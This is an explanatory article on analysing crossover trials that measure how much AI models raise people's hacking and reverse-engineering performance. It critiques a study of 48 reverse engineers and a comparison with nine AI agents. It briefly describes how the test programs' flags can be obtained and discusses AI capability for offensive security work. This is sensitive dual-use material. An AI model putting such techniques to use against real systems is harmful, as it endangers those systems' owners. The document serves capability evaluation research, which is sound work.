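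Leaving out a term can distort the standard error of uplift even if the estimate stays the same. Without the operator effect, the model would treat the 80 attempts as the work of 80 people, and the standard error would be 5.6 points instead of 4.0. Only 19 of the 83 eye-treatment trials that Li and colleagues reviewed reported a standard error or confidence interval that allowed for the pairing. Without the target term, the model would treat the 10-point gap between the warehouse and the clinic as random variation, and the standard error would rise to 4.3.

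The period term matters most when the sequences differ in size. Wang, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors*, simulated trials with three times as many people in one sequence as in the other. A model without a period term produced too many false positives when scores changed between periods. Liu and Zhang recommend a regression that estimates the condition's effect separately in each period and then averages the two estimates, with standard errors that allow for correlation between each person's scores. The method gives the two sequences equal weight whatever their size.

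Each operator attacks each target only once, so the uplift at the warehouse alone has to be estimated by comparing the 20 people who worked with the agent there with the 20 who didn't. The standard error of this estimate is 7.9 points, twice that of the average uplift over both targets. To compare teams with the agent alone, the analyst fits the model without the agent-alone runs, because they have no operator, period or sequence, and then subtracts their mean from the team mean.

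### Success-or-failure outcomes

For an outcome such as reaching the internal network, the same terms predict the log-odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 40% means odds of 0.67.

The change of scale affects whether the effect of practice cancels out. In the earlier example, 40% of operators succeed alone on a first attempt and 95% succeed with the agent, so practice has less room to raise the team rate. If practice multiplies everyone's odds of success by 1.5, the solo rate rises to 50% and the team rate to 96.6%, but the gains are equal in log-odds and cancel. This also assumes that practice multiplies odds, which nobody knows in advance.

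In small trials, the model can also fail to produce a usable estimate. In the imagined crossover, 6 of 40 operators succeed both times, 20 succeed only with the agent, 14 never succeed, and none succeeds only when working alone. The estimated odds ratio then has no upper limit, so software may print an extremely large number or fail. Researchers can still report the difference in success rates, which is 50 percentage points. Even when the model runs, they should convert its odds ratio into success rates for each condition, because the ratio describes a single operator and is larger than the one calculated from the overall rates.

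### Three explanations for the same four averages

The sequence term in the worked example is 6 points, although random assignment should make the two groups equally good on average. Those 6 points are half of the 12 that operators gained by learning from the agent. The other half raises the period term from 10 to 16 and lowers uplift from 20 to 14.

An analyst who saw only the four averages couldn't know this. Besides carryover and an uplift that changes between attempts, the two explanations already described, a difference in ability between the groups would produce exactly the same numbers:

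| | Carryover | Unequal ability | Changing uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on a first attempt | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Uplift on a second attempt | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Practice gain | 10 | 16 | 22 alone, 10 with the agent |
| Carryover from team to solo work | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of the TH operators | 0 | 6 | 0 |

With 20 people in each sequence, the difference in average ability has a standard error of 5.6 points, so one group would be at least 6 points better than the other by chance in about 28% of trials. If that happened here, the pooled estimate of 14 is right and the first-attempt estimate of 20 is too high. If carryover or a changing uplift explains the gap between the estimates, the first attempts give the correct figure for newcomers and the pooled estimate is too low.

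### The two-stage rule

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed choosing between the two estimates with a significance test. The analyst adds each operator's two scores and compares the totals between sequences. Every operator makes one solo attempt and one team attempt, so uplift and practice contribute equally to both totals. Only carryover, an uplift that changes, or chance can make the totals differ. In the example the totals average 110 in the HT sequence and 122 in the TH sequence, and the 12-point gap equals λ_TH − λ_HT.

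If the gap is significant, the analyst discards the second attempts; otherwise, the analyst uses both periods. *Testing Times* (Senn, 2020) explains that statisticians generally ran the carryover test at the 10% level instead of 5% because it has so little power. Choosing the analysis this way became routine. When Senn joined a drug company in 1987, its programmers had written software that ran the test, chose the analysis and printed the p-value.

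Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the rule fails even when there is no carryover. *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (Kabaila and Giri, 2008) reports that Freeman found the rule's 95% confidence intervals can contain the true effect far less than 95% of the time, and that he called the rule "too potentially misleading to be of practical use".

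Senn simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients with no treatment effect, no carryover and a within-person correlation of 0.7. At the 5% level, about 50 trials should give a false positive. The crossover analysis gave 50 false positives and the first-period analysis gave 53, but the two-stage rule gave 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and the first-period comparison was also significant in 48 of those, so an analyst who switched to the first-period data because of the carryover test had almost a 50% chance of a false positive.

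This happens because a chance difference in ability between the two groups affects both tests. If the TH operators happen to be 12 points better at hacking, true uplift is 20 points and there is no carryover, the totals differ by 24 points. That difference is significant at the 10% level, so an analyst following the rule discards the second attempts. The first attempts alone give an uplift of 32 points, because they compare stronger operators who had the agent with weaker operators who didn't. The pooled estimate would have been 20, because each operator's ability cancels out.

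Kabaila and Giri give the correlation between the carryover test and the first-period estimate as √((1 + ρ)/2). At ρ = 0.7 this is 0.92, the value Senn also found in the simulation. At ρ = 0.5 it is 0.87, and the two-stage rule would give about 8% false positives overall and 37% after a significant carryover test.

Real carryover makes the rule's intervals even worse. In the worked example, its 95% interval would contain the true uplift about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for always pooling and 95% for always using first attempts. Liu and Zhang calculated that, in a survey experiment on support for welfare spending, coverage fell from 92% with no carryover gap to 43% with a gap of 0.19 on a three-point scale. Larger samples eventually restore coverage, but only because the test then nearly always rejects pooling, so the trial loses the precision that was the reason for using a crossover.

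Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complains that the rule was still in use more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. Senn, D'Angelo and Potvin, in *Carry-over in cross-over trials in bioequivalence*, say that statisticians disagree about testing for carryover first in longer designs such as HTT and THH, where some estimates of carryover compare people with themselves.

### What the carryover test can detect

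The two-stage rule might still seem to offer some protection, since a trial with serious carryover would at least fail the test. In a trial of normal size it usually wouldn't. One operator's total has a variance of 2σ²(1 + ρ). Each sequence contains N/2 operators, so the difference between the average totals has a variance of

8σ²(1 + ρ)/N

With 40 operators, σ = 25 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 13.7 points. The test would give a significant result this often:

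| True difference between λ_TH and λ_HT | Bias in uplift | Significant at 5% | Significant at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 12 | 6 | 14% | 23% |
| 13.7 | 6.8 | 17% | 26% |
| 20 | 10 | 31% | 43% |
| 40 | 20 | 83% | 90% |

The row for 13.7 points shows the crossover's break-even point, which always equals one standard error of the test. The test at the 5% level therefore misses a difference of this size 83% of the time, regardless of the number of operators, the spread of their scores or the correlation between them.

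Recruiting enough operators to give the carryover test adequate power would make the crossover pointless. Detecting the 12-point difference in the worked example with 80% probability takes about 410 operators. With that many, first attempts alone would estimate uplift with a standard error of 2.5 points. Liu and Zhang make the argument in general terms. The carryover test always has less power than a test of the treatment effect on first-period data, provided that the same person's scores are not negatively correlated and the carryover gap is no larger than the treatment effect.

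Liu and Zhang also added artificial carryover to real data to see whether the test would detect it. In the welfare experiment, 453 people answered a question about government spending twice, once with the word "welfare" and once with "assistance to the poor". The wording changed the answers by about 0.28 points. Liu and Zhang then subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone in one sequence. This made the difference in carryover between the sequences more than two-thirds as large as the wording effect, but the test result was still not significant.

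A confidence interval shows how far carryover could have biased the estimate, which a report that says only "we found no significant carryover" leaves out. In the worked example, the observed 12-point difference has a 95% interval from −15 to 39, so the pooled uplift could be about 7 points too high or 19 too low.

### Adding a carryover term to the model

Some statisticians would skip the test and always estimate carryover in the model. With two sequences and two periods, the carryover term has to replace the sequence term, because four averages allow only four estimates. This leaves only the comparison of first attempts, as subtracting the estimated bias does.

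Wang and colleagues give an example from a trial in which 48 people rated their vision from 0 to 100 with a new contact lens and with a standard one. The pooled analysis put the new lens ahead by 19.9 points, with a standard error of 4.2. Adding a carryover term to the model changed the estimate to 24.6, with a standard error of 7.7. Using only the first period's ratings also gave 24.6, with a standard error of 7.4.

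A measurement before the first attempt improves this somewhat. Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, simulated 32-patient trials with a baseline measurement, a true effect of 2 points and carryover of 1 point. A model without a carryover term gave an average estimate of 1.5. Adding the term raised the average to 2.0, but it tripled the variance and cut the chance of detecting the effect from 63% to 43%. When the baseline predicted the first-period score much better than the second-period score, that chance fell less, from 75% to 68%.

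Sparrow and colleagues recommend including the term. But the result is essentially a comparison of first-period scores adjusted for the baseline, which needs only one full attempt from each operator. Senn, in *The AB/BA crossover*, also concludes that baselines don't cure carryover and that any sensible analysis depends on assumptions about it.

An analyst can also take a weighted average of the pooled and first-attempt estimates. Freeman recommended a Bayesian method by Andy Grieve, in which the analyst states beforehand how large carryover is likely to be. For example, if the analyst expects the crossover's bias to be around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate moves 35% of the way from the pooled uplift of 14 to the first-attempt figure of 20, giving 16 with an interval from 5 to 27. The weight changes smoothly with the assumption, so no single test result can abruptly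 change the estimate. The original method treats the size of carryover as unrelated to the size of the treatment effect, but a weak drug is unlikely to leave a large residue. Grieve later found this flaw, which is explained in a comment on Senn's article.

That objection is weaker for hacking, because an expert might gain only 5 points from working with the agent and still learn a technique worth 10 points in later solo work. Designers of hacking trials therefore can't simply rely on the medical argument that carryover must be a small fraction of the effect.

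Kabaila and Giri constructed an interval that doesn't need this assumption. It contains the true effect 95% of the time whatever the carryover, and gets shorter if there is none. But at ρ = 0.5 it is only 8% shorter than the first-attempt interval in the best case and 6% longer in the worst, whereas pooling halves the length. They also calculate that, for any ρ up to about 0.92, a trial that used the same number of attempts on separate groups would do better. So nearly all of a crossover's advantage depends on assuming that carryover is about equal.

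### Deciding in advance and varying the assumptions

Senn advises never using the two-stage rule, and running crossovers only where knowledge of the treatment makes carryover unlikely. He writes that "statistical manipulation is not the cure for carry-over." In a hacking trial, researchers have to justify pooling from what they know about the operators and the task, and they should write down that justification before the first attempt that counts.

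For a trial of 40 operators, a reasonable plan would name the pooled uplift and the first-attempt margin over the agent as the main results. It would also report the first-attempt uplift beside the pooled one, whatever their values. For 160 operators, the main analysis of both the uplift and the margin should use first attempts. Researchers can choose either the pooled or the first-attempt estimate as the main one, but they must choose before the scores are in.

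The next step is to show how the conclusions change with the assumptions. The pooled uplift is too low by half of λ_TH − λ_HT, so the analyst adds that amount back for a range of plausible values:

| Assumed λ_TH − λ_HT | Corrected uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 9 | 1 to 17 |
| 0 | 14 | 6 to 22 |
| 12 | 20 | 12 to 28 |
| 20 | 24 | 16 to 32 |

Anyone who finds this whole range plausible can conclude that uplift is between 1 and 32 points. The result would stop being significant only if solo practice helped later team work at least 12.5 points more than team practice helped later solo work.

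The margin over the agent is much more fragile. With A = 55 and 100 agent runs, the pooled estimate is 10 points with a standard error of 4.2, and it is too high by half of π + λ_HT:

| Assumed π + λ_HT | Corrected margin over the agent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 to 18 |
| 5 | 7.5 | −1 to 16 |
| 10 | 5 | −3 to 13 |
| 20 | 0 | −8 to 8 |

A gain of 3.4 points between attempts is enough to make the result non-significant, and most operators probably gain more than that from learning where the tools are. The same 40 people can therefore provide solid evidence of uplift but almost no evidence of synergy.

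Liu and Zhang applied this kind of analysis to their eight social-science papers, calculating how large a carryover gap would make each significant result non-significant. The required gap averaged 1.17 times the estimated effect, more than three times the average measured gap. The weakest case was a paper with comparisons of only 24 people, where a gap of 0.43 times the effect would have been enough. Its measured gap was larger, at 0.52 times the effect, but in the direction that makes an effect look too small.

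Better evidence about carryover comes from randomly assigning people to different designs. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six survey experiments with 13,163 Americans. Some participants answered only after seeing one version of the material, and others answered twice. Effects were slightly but consistently weaker among those who answered twice. Liu and Zhang, citing a later version of the study, put the reduction at roughly 20%. Jordan and colleagues still prefer repeated measurement for most surveys because the gain in precision usually outweighs this reduction.

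If a hacking crossover also shrank effects by 20%, a true uplift of 20 points would appear as 16. That 4-point bias would be tolerable with 40 operators but not with 160. However, the 20% figure comes from surveys that asked for opinions within a single questionnaire, and half of the experiments measured people before and after one treatment instead of giving them two. It should therefore be only one of the values in a sensitivity analysis.

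### What published crossovers do

Few published studies handle these problems well. Frattini and colleagues checked how 67 crossovers in software engineering dealt with four threats: practice or fatigue, a favourable order of conditions, differences between people, and carryover. The studies properly addressed 29.5% of the threats and ignored 47% without mentioning them. No study included all four threats in its statistical model. The median experiment had 21 participants, so few were large enough for a carryover test to be very informative.

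The wider literature is probably worse, because Frattini and colleagues included only papers that cited a set of guidelines on analysing crossovers. Those guidelines recommend the mixed model, but many of the papers used simple significance tests that leave out period and sequence.

Only two of the 67 experiments, about 3%, modelled carryover. Another six tested for it separately, and 17 acknowledged it as a limitation. Not modelling carryover is the easiest failing to defend, because in a design with two sequences, a carryover term would have left those studies unable to use their second-period data. Acknowledging the threat may have been the better choice. However, the acknowledgements lacked a number, such as how much carryover it would take to change the conclusion. Readers often can't calculate this themselves, since the data for half of the 48 papers were never available or no longer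 are.

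## Judging a finished study: 48 reverse engineers, two programs and nine AI models

Reverse engineers work out what a program does without its source code, for example to analyse malware or to find a way into a system. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues), presented at a security conference in February 2026, reports a crossover in which 48 people each analysed two programs, one with a language model's help and one without. Later that year, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) gave the same programs to nine AI models working alone. Few hacking studies come this close to covering humans alone, AI alone and humans working with AI. *Decompiling the Synergy* also won a Distinguished Paper Award, so it is a fair test of how much a reader can conclude from a well-regarded crossover.

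### Two programs and one assistant

Half of the participants called themselves experts and half novices. Basque and colleagues recruited them mainly through personal and professional contacts and sought people who had already used language models for reverse engineering. Everyone worked in IDA Pro, whose decompiler turns machine code into something closer to readable source code. They could read the code but not run it.

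Both programs protect a flag. RPC is a server that takes commands. To get its flag, an attacker has to find the administrator's name in the code, guess a key that depends on the clock, and send the right commands in the right order. Secrets is an encrypted file manager. One of its commands opens files outside the user's folder, including a file with a scrambled version of the administrator's key. The key depends on only two bytes, so an attacker can try every possibility.

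Participants had to explain how to get each flag, and two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8. They gave up to seven points for particular insights, such as recognising an encryption algorithm, and one more for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 753 of 768 decisions about whether to award a point.

One random draw decided which program each person analysed first, and another decided which program came with the language model. This gives the same four sequences as in the warehouse and the clinic, although the paper doesn't report how many people followed each one. With the model switched on, participants could ask it to summarise a function, suggest names, identify a known algorithm or look for vulnerabilities, or type their own questions into a chat window. The default model, GPT-4o, answered questions about the code but took no steps of its own, so each "team" in this study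 was a person with an assistant rather than an agent.

### Faster novices, little change for experts

The main measure is the understanding rate, a participant's score divided by minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without the model and 0.07 with it (p = 0.03). The effect size was 0.38. If this is Cliff's delta, as it appears to be, a novice's assisted attempt had a higher rate than an unassisted one about 69% of the time. Experts' rate rose slightly, but the change was not significant.

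With the model, experts got through some standard algorithms much faster but spent longer on two functions the researchers had written specially. The model could also do harm. Three people described a nonexistent vulnerability in RPC after the model suggested one. People who asked it to look for vulnerabilities also tended to score lower.

A rate combines understanding with speed. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has the same rate as someone who earns 7 in 70, and participants chose when to stop. So novices may have understood more with the model, or understood the same amount sooner. That matters if the concern is whether AI lets novices do things they otherwise couldn't. The averages over all attempts, with and without the model, are:

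| | RPC | Secrets | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' score | 5.38 | 4.21 | 4.80 |
| Novices' score | 3.79 | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Experts' time, minutes | 64.6 | 69.3 | 66.9 |
| Novices' time, minutes | 70.7 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Basque and colleagues also give average scores without the model, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, which almost exactly match the averages over all attempts. If these figures are right, the model barely changed average scores, and novices gained only speed. A reporting error is more likely, because the same passage gives novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which is close to the average of 0.04 and 0.07. The published figures therefore don't show how much the model changed anyone's score.

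### Were the programs equally hard?

Basque and colleagues tried to make the programs equally hard by matching them on standard measures of code. Each has 26 functions, and RPC has 427 lines while Secrets has 461. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, is 29 for RPC and 31 for Secrets. Halstead difficulty, calculated from the number and variety of symbols, is 139 for RPC and 141 for Secrets. But Halstead effort is 22% higher for Secrets.

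Such measures are a weak guide to what people find hard. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which no measure, including lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, accurately measured how easy code was to understand. It also describes a study in which cyclomatic complexity did correlate with students' exam results. Matching programs on these measures can prevent a large mismatch in difficulty, but people still have to attempt the programs to show whether they are similarly hard.

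The researchers did check this with people, by comparing scores on the attempts without the model. They found no significant difference between the programs (p = 0.68) and concluded that the difficulty was similar. An equivalence test would have tested whether the data rule out a gap that matters, and these data probably don't. The group figures in the paper by Doria and colleagues imply that scores on each program had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. With about 24 people per program, a p-value of 0.68 corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about a point in either direction.

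The averages over all 96 attempts suggest a real gap between the two programs. Experts scored 1.17 points lower on Secrets than on the other program, and novices 1.33 points lower. Because the same 48 people attempted both, the average gap of 1.25 points is more than three standard errors from zero, provided that the within-person correlation, ρ, is not negative. Secrets may have been harder to understand, or its points may have been harder to earn, since the two scoring lists differ, and either would affect a comparison of scores in the same way.

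The gap is large overall but nearly absent without the model. If about half of the participants had the model on each program, the assisted attempts must have averaged at least 2.3 points more on RPC than on Secrets. The model may have helped much more with RPC, where participants sent about 940 of their 1,517 requests. Alternatively, the people who had the model on RPC may have happened to be about a point better than the others. They did Secrets alone, so their ability would have raised the unaided Secrets scores and hidden the gap in the unaided comparison.

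The researchers' summary, published by the French research institute EURECOM, says the benefit to novices was consistent across both programs. But it doesn't give the rates for each program, which would help settle the matter.

It is also unclear how many participants thought the programs were similarly difficult. According to the paper's text, 43 of 48 agreed that they were, but its table of answers shows 31 agreeing, 5 neutral and 12 disagreeing.

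None of this changes the main result much, because a difficulty gap between the programs biases estimated uplift only if people had the model more often on one program than on the other. If a coin flip decided which program each novice did with the model, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would occur about 31% of the time. Novices' average scores divided by their average times differ by roughly 0.02 points a minute between the programs, so a 15 to 9 split would shift estimated uplift by about 0.005 points a minute, a sixth of the reported gain of 0.03. Basque and colleagues could remove the doubt by publishing how many people had the model on each program.

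### What "vastly different" programs rule out

Basque and colleagues address carryover by making "two vastly different challenges", which they say ensures that seeing one doesn't affect performance on the other. This is a good argument about knowledge of the target. Knowing that a password key depends on the clock doesn't help someone find a command that opens the wrong files, and the scoring lists have no algorithm in common. Limiting transfer is also the right priority when the programs are swapped between conditions, even if they then differ somewhat in difficulty.

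However, people can still learn things on the first program that apply to the second. Those who began with the model, for example, may have got into the habit of summarising each function before reading it closely.

There is some evidence of such learning in security work. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) had 58 people detect phishing messages or network intrusions and reports a learning effect when they moved from working with a language model to working alone. Ordinary practice could account for part of that effect, but using different targets wouldn't prevent this kind of change.

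Frattini and colleagues found that researchers had dismissed 9.7% of the threats to validity in software engineering crossover studies by saying that the design made them negligible. They object that counterbalancing spreads these effects evenly across the conditions but does not remove them.

Several features of this study suggest that carryover was modest. An attempt took little more than an hour on average, and people could take a break of any length before the next one. The participants had used language models for reverse engineering before, so one more session probably taught them less than it would have taught newcomers. The assistant explained code but didn't demonstrate a whole attack, which a current agent would do.

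Carryover is also unlikely to explain the benefit to novices. It biases the uplift estimate by half of λ_HT − λ_TH. To produce the whole gain of 0.03 points a minute, an unaided attempt would have to improve later assisted work by 0.06 points a minute more than an assisted attempt improved later unaided work, which is more than novices' entire unaided rate. If novices learned from the model, the true benefit was larger than the estimate. But the p-value of 0.03 is less certain than the direction of the result, because a carryover difference of less than 0.01 that inflated the estimate would be enough to push the p-value above 0.05.

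Participants also worked online without supervision, so secret use of a chatbot during the unaided attempt could have made uplift look too small.

### One person's two attempts are not independent

EURECOM's summary says that each participant was "acting as their own control". The statistical tests don't use this feature. Basque and colleagues compare attempts with and without the model as if they came from two separate groups of people, and they report no paired, period or sequence analysis. A mixed model could include all of these:

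| Analysis | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Pairing each person's attempts | Removes lasting differences in skill. Novices' p-value would fall from 0.03 to about 0.01 if ρ is 0.25, or 0.002 if ρ is 0.5 |
| Program | Separates the 1.25-point gap from random error and corrects for an uneven split |
| Period | Shows whether people improved or tired between attempts |
| Sequence | Allows a comparison of first attempts only, which carryover can't affect |

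Ignoring the pairing probably made the tests too conservative. This makes the novices' result more credible but weakens the conclusion that the model "does not impact" experts' understanding rate. With 24 attempts on each side, a test for independent groups would miss a true gain of half a standard deviation more often than not, so the analysis may have missed a real gain among experts.

The claim that novices gain more than experts also needs its own test, because a significant result for one group and a non-significant result for the other don't show that their gains differ. Even if experts had gained nothing, the difference between the two groups' gains would have a p-value of about 0.13, assuming equally variable rates. Pairing could reduce that to about 0.03 at ρ = 0.5. The finding that novices with the model reached expert level is also based on a non-significant difference, so they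 could still have been well behind.

Comparing first attempts would be less informative, because each group would have only about 12 novices. A benefit of the same size would then be about 1.5 standard errors from zero. The averages would still be worth publishing, because a large difference between first and second attempts would be a warning sign.

Outside researchers can't do these analyses, because Basque and colleagues withhold individual data to protect participants' privacy, but offer aggregate figures on request. They could give the number of people, the mean and the standard deviation for each combination of program, order and condition, and the correlation between people's two attempts, all separately for experts and novices. Half of the papers that Frattini and colleagues reviewed already show their periods and sequences in a table or figure, so adding the results for each would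 take little extra work.

### Nine models on the same programs

Doria and colleagues ran each of nine models five times on each program. The models controlled IDA Pro through 61 software tools and, like the human participants, couldn't run the code. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded both people's and agents' explanations on the seven specific points, but not on the eighth, which was for a complete solution. Its decisions matched the consensus of three human graders in 94.5% of the 200 checked, all of which were on agents' explanations.

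The three best models and the human participants scored as follows:

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| All 48 people | 4.2 | 3.2 |

These three models were also faster, taking about 11 minutes on each program, while the top people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. The other six models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 2.2 and 3.2.

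The statistical reasoning here is better than in the check on the programs' difficulty. Doria and colleagues write that "a difference test cannot show that two groups are the same", so they use a non-inferiority test, the one-sided form of an equivalence test, to check whether the data rule out an agent scoring more than one point below the top people. The three models pass on both programs.

For the human reference on each program, Doria and colleagues ranked all 48 participants by understanding rate and took the best ten. Some of those ten probably ranked high through luck as well as skill. The ranking also seems to include people who had the language model, because the groups of 10, 28 and 10 account for every participant on each program. Doria and colleagues describe the reference group as unassisted when they compare how people and agents navigate the code, which doesn't fit those numbers.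 The reference therefore mixes the best human-alone and team attempts, so it can't serve as H.

Some of the models may have had an advantage too, because they could have seen the code in training. The programs and their source code were public before those models finished training, but the scoring lists and participants' explanations were not public.

### Three conditions without a synergy estimate

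In one paper, people averaged 4.2 on RPC, about half of them with a language model. In the other, GPT-5.5 Pro alone scored 6.8. The difference of −2.6 doesn't show whether people make GPT-5.5 Pro worse, because none of them worked with it.

The teams used an earlier generation of AI than the agents did. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report for October to December 2024, says that more than 39 people had already taken part. They could ask GPT-4o or a similar model to explain code, whereas the agents of 2026 searched the programs themselves. T − A would therefore combine the human contribution with about two years of progress in AI.

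Replacing H with the top ten people would add another error, because comparing an average team with selected people would make teams look worse than they are. On Secrets, for instance, the reference score is 5.5, while the average participant scored 3.2. Scores from both periods would also include part of the practice gain, which the agents don't have.

We can safely conclude that the best agents do better on these programs than a typical person working alone. For the unaided average on RPC to equal GPT-5.5 Pro's 6.8, the assisted average would have to be about 1.6, which would mean that using the language model had made people do far worse. Since A is above H, synergy is T − A, and the only missing number is the score of a team that includes a current agent.

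### One more group of operators

One new group of 24 people who have never seen the programs could supply that number. Each person would analyse one program with GPT-5.5 Pro, half on RPC and half on Secrets, and would make only one attempt, so there would be no practice gain or carryover. They would use the same model version, tools and seven-point scoring as the agent working alone. Any prior exposure the agent had to the source code would matter less than in a comparison with unaided people, because it would have the same advantage with or without a partner.

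This group would show whether people make the agent perform worse. If scores vary as much as in the original study, the standard error of T − A would be about 0.4 points, and the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 1.1 points. Including both experts and novices would give some indication of whether experts intervene more usefully, but with only 12 of each, the trial would detect only a large difference.

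The group couldn't show much of a gain, because GPT-5.5 Pro already averages 6.4 out of 7 and even a perfect team would add only 0.6 points. The one place to look for a gain is Secrets, where GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6 in all five runs. If it missed the same point each time, a person who usually notices that point could supply it. Doria and colleagues could use the scores they already have to check whether the model's misses were the same.

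People would have more to contribute on larger programs. The best agents jumped between distant parts of the code and rarely reread it. On RPC, 8% of a typical run's function views were of functions it had already seen, compared with 86% for the top people. This works while the whole program fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Doria and colleagues found that 39.1% of the Windows applications they sampled were too large for a million-token window, even after decompilation. People might help there by choosing what to reread, but the study's two programs are too small to test that.

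A trial on larger programs would also need new agent-alone runs. These should happen at the same time as the team attempts, just as Tang and colleagues ran their agents during the competition. Measuring uplift from a current agent would require adding a group randomly assigned to work without it.
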